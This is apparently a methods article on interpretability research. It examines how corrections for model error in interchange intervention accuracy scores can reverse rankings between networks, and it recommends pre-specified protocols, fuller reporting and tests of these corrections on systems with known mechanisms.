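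Across four benchmarks, 221 of 270 pairs had a winner under the rule, 16 were reversals and 33 were undecided. Averaging the protocols first would have produced a single winner for 15 of the 16 reversals. But 15 of the reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B, so they are not independent evidence of how common reversals are.

In simulations where one model was better under both protocols, the more cautious rule identified the winner for 89.5% of pairs, while averaging did so for nearly all of them. But when the simulated ranking reversed between protocols, averaging produced a false overall winner for 64.6% of pairs, and the rule never did.

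For explanations, the protocols could be resampling and mean replacement, or several kinds of alignment. Because a conclusion must hold under every protocol, one badly distorted test could block a justified conclusion. Researchers who distrust zero replacement for a particular network should exclude it before they see the results, and say why. Li and Ni also gave all models the same questions, which cancels some of the sampling noise. Researchers can usually do this when they compare two networks on one task, but different tasks have different prompts, so the intervals for comparisons between tasks will generally be wider.

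### Two models and four scores

The two networks from the beginning, with IIAs of 0.86 and 0.68, show how the choice of correction can decide a comparison. All the numbers in this example are invented. Model A answers 95% of prompts correctly and model B 70%. The task has two possible answers, the chance level is 0.50, and the explanation predicts correct answers. A researcher tests 200 pairs of inputs in each model, with these results:

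| Pairs | Successful swaps in A | Successful swaps in B |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs answered correctly | 161 of 181 | 78 of 98 |
| At least one answered wrongly | 11 of 19 | 58 of 102 |
| All | 172 of 200 | 136 of 200 |

The same swaps give four different comparisons. The intervals assume that the researcher knows the accuracies and the chance level exactly.

| Score | A | B | A minus B | 95% interval for the difference |
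|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IIA | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| Divided by accuracy | 0.91 | 0.97 | −0.07 | −0.17 to 0.04 |
| Scaled between chance and accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.44 to 0.24 |
| Correctly answered pairs only | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.19 |

A has the higher raw and filtered scores, while B has the higher scores on the other two measures, but neither of B's leads is statistically significant. B's raw IIA has a standard error of 0.033. Scaling divides this by 0.20, the range between chance and B's accuracy, so the scaled score has a standard error of about 0.165. If the researcher had also estimated B's accuracy from only 200 prompts, that would rise to about 0.22. Even with exact accuracies, the researcher would need about 2,300 pairs per model for the interval around a difference of 0.10 between the scaled scores to exclude zero.

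B's lead also depends on the chance level. If B's chance level were 0.60 instead of 0.50, its scaled score would fall from 0.90 to 0.80, the same as A's. Random rotations in the Alpaca study gave baselines from 0.50 to 0.60, so a researcher who assumes the chance level instead of measuring it could realistically make an error this large.

More pairs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't make the four scores agree. With enough data, the raw and filtered scores would show A significantly ahead, and the other two would show B significantly ahead. The researcher has to decide which assumption fits the models.

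In B, swaps succeed in 80% of pairs where it answered both inputs correctly but in only 57% of the others. The success rates would be about equal if B's mistakes arose in its last layers regardless of the input. The large difference suggests that the swaps carry mistakes over from the original inputs, so excluding incorrectly answered inputs makes more sense than dividing by accuracy. A scores higher than B after this filtering, even though filtering tends to leave easier inputs for the weaker model, which should help B. The evidence for A is modest, however, because the interval for the difference in filtered scores only just excludes zero.

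### What to fix and what to report

The example suggests an order of work. Researchers should make four decisions before they calculate any scores, since each could otherwise be used to favour a preferred explanation:

1. **The target.** Decide whether the explanation should predict the correct answer or the network's own answer, and use the same target for every network.
2. **The items.** Use the same prompts and pairs for all networks where possible, with equal shares of swaps that should and shouldn't change the answer. If a filter removes pairs, state the rule and how many remain in each network.
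3. **The interventions.** Choose the type of replacement, the places to search and the kind of alignment. If there are several protocols, decide which of them have to agree before naming a winner.
4. **The baseline.** Measure the chance level in the same way in every network, for example with random rotations or random circuits of the same size.

The report should give the raw score, the task accuracy, the chance level and the reliability separately for each network and protocol. Readers can calculate most corrected scores from these numbers, but they can't recover the numbers from a corrected score alone.

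A corrected score can follow, with its interval and the assumption behind it. For model B, the scaled score would be 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 1.22, assuming a perfect explanation would score 0.70. Without the interval, readers could not see that the score is nearly uninformative.

Finally, the researcher should check whether the ranking stays the same under every correction whose assumptions are plausible for these networks. If it does, the choice of correction hardly matters. If it changes, the result is that the ranking depends on the assumption, and the most useful next step is an experiment that tests the assumption. In the example, that would mean finding out where B's mistakes arise.

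*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory behind interchange interventions, points out that IIA equals ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input, because each swap replaces the network's values with identical ones. Comparing the two numbers on the same prompts is therefore a quick check of the procedure. If they differ, the code probably contains a mistake.

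The other check is to compare a model or an explanation with itself. Li and Ni split 16 protocols (combinations of wording and option order) in half and compared each model's scores on the two halves. Because both scores came from the same model, any winner was false. Their rule produced a false winner in 3.6% of splits, while averaging the protocols first produced one in 18.7%. A researcher could similarly score one explanation twice, using different wordings each time. If the two scores often differ significantly, the procedure's intervals are too narrow to support conclusions that extend to other wordings.

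Comparisons between tasks are harder because the explanations also differ in how detailed they are. An IIA of 0.90 on one task for an explanation that includes only the final answer is less impressive than 0.80 on another for a detailed explanation.

Comparing each explanation with its best rival on the same network can help. For Alpaca, "Left and Right Boundary" scored 0.86 and the better of the two rejected models scored 0.72, a gap of 0.14. An explanation that scored only 0.75 on another task would have a larger advantage, 0.25, if its best rival scored 0.50. Subtracting the scores removes anything that adds the same amount to both, but mistakes that shrink both scores towards chance also shrink the gap. The gap also depends on how good a rival the researcher could think of.

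### Testing a correction on known mechanisms

Corrections have to be checked on simulated systems, because nobody knows how good the explanations of real language models are. The benchmark by Méloux and colleagues from July 2026 pairs ten systems with explanations known to be valid and with deliberately broken versions of them. One system is an electronic circuit that adds two small numbers. Its valid explanation describes the logic gates correctly, and one broken version replaces "exactly one of the two" with "at least one of the two". Other systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, a computer processor and a small compiled transformer. To pass, a measure must give valid explanations an error of at most 0.10 and broken ones an error of at least 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1.

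They also constructed six cases in which a broken explanation is especially hard to detect, and IIA detected two. In one of the cases it missed, the system doubles its input x to get an intermediate value m, then adds 3. The broken explanation instead triples x to get m, then multiplies m by 2/3 and adds 3. Both output 2x + 3. An interchange intervention replaces m in the system and in the explanation with the value each computes on another input, so their outputs still match. Setting m directly to 6 in both reveals the difference, because the system then outputs 9 while the explanation predicts 7.

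Whether IIA should detect this case depends on what the explanation claims. If m stands for a voltage, the explanation gives the wrong voltage. If m stands for a direction in a network's activations with no natural unit, tripling instead of doubling may just label the same quantity differently.

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called causal abstraction error, which sets variables directly and disturbs the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. It detected all six cases, and 30 interventions were enough for most systems. More interventions are needed when the explanation's errors are rarer.

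Model error would make this much harder. If a network never makes mistakes and the swaps have no side effects, a single mismatch shows that the explanation is wrong. Testing about 60 swaps then gives a 95% chance of exposing an explanation that fails on 5% of swaps. But if the network's own mistakes cause mismatches in 15% of swaps, the researcher has to distinguish 15% from 20%. This takes about 620 swaps for the same chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The researcher also needs an accurate estimate of the 15%, which a correction for model error is supposed to provide.

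The benchmark doesn't yet test such corrections, because it doesn't vary task accuracy separately from the quality of the explanation. It also counts added noise as a reason to reject an explanation. In the compiled transformer, for example, one invalid version has random noise in its internal values. A correction that removed the effect of this noise would therefore fail the test. To evaluate corrections, researchers would have to relabel these cases as valid explanations of noisy systems.

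They could then combine valid and broken explanations with several levels of accuracy and noise. A useful correction should give a valid explanation about the same score at every level, and separate valid from broken explanations better than the raw score does. The test should also include different kinds of mistakes, as a small calculation shows. Imagine three networks for a yes/no task with a chance level of 0.50:

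- The flawless network makes no mistakes.
- The second network has an accuracy of 0.85 because its final step reverses the answer for 15% of internal states. Every swap creates a new state, which has the same 15% chance of a reversal.
- The third network also has an accuracy of 0.85, but because it misreads 15% of its inputs. Whenever a misread input is involved, it gives the wrong answer.

The valid explanation has the right variables in the right places. The broken one predicts the opposite answer in 10% of swaps.

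| Score | Explanation | Flawless network | Mistakes in the final step | Misread inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IIA | Valid | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| | Broken | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Divided by accuracy | Valid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| | Broken | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Scaled between chance and accuracy | Valid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| | Broken | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Correctly answered pairs only | Valid | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
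| | Broken | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Scaling between chance and accuracy completely removes the effect of mistakes in the final step, but when the model misreads inputs, it scores the valid explanation below the broken explanation of a flawless network. Filtering completely removes the effect of misread inputs but produces the same wrong ranking when the mistakes are in the final step. Dividing by accuracy, like scaling, fails for misread inputs. A benchmark with only one kind of mistake could therefore make scaling or filtering look perfect.

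No published study appears to have tested corrected faithfulness scores on networks with known mechanisms. Li and Ni tested their noise correction on simulated data with known true correlations, not on explanations of a network. Geng and colleagues tested uncorrected scores on networks with known mechanisms. Combining the two approaches would be straightforward, since compiled transformers are small and researchers can add mistakes and noise wherever they like.

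The known mechanisms must be reliable too, and circuits found in language models are a weaker standard than built-in ones. In the study by Geng and colleagues, a published circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions agreed with the full model on only 34% of answers, and three of the four automated methods found circuits that did slightly better on average. Even with a compiled transformer, the correct circuit can depend on the type of replacement, so researchers have to label a circuit as valid or broken separately for each protocol.

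It is also unclear which simulated mistakes resemble those of real language models. In the models that failed to close parentheses, sound components competed with faulty ones, which differs from both misreading the input and reversing the result in the final step. Adding a simulated network with two competing mechanisms would be useful because it would test a correction on a case where the valid explanation includes the source of the mistakes.
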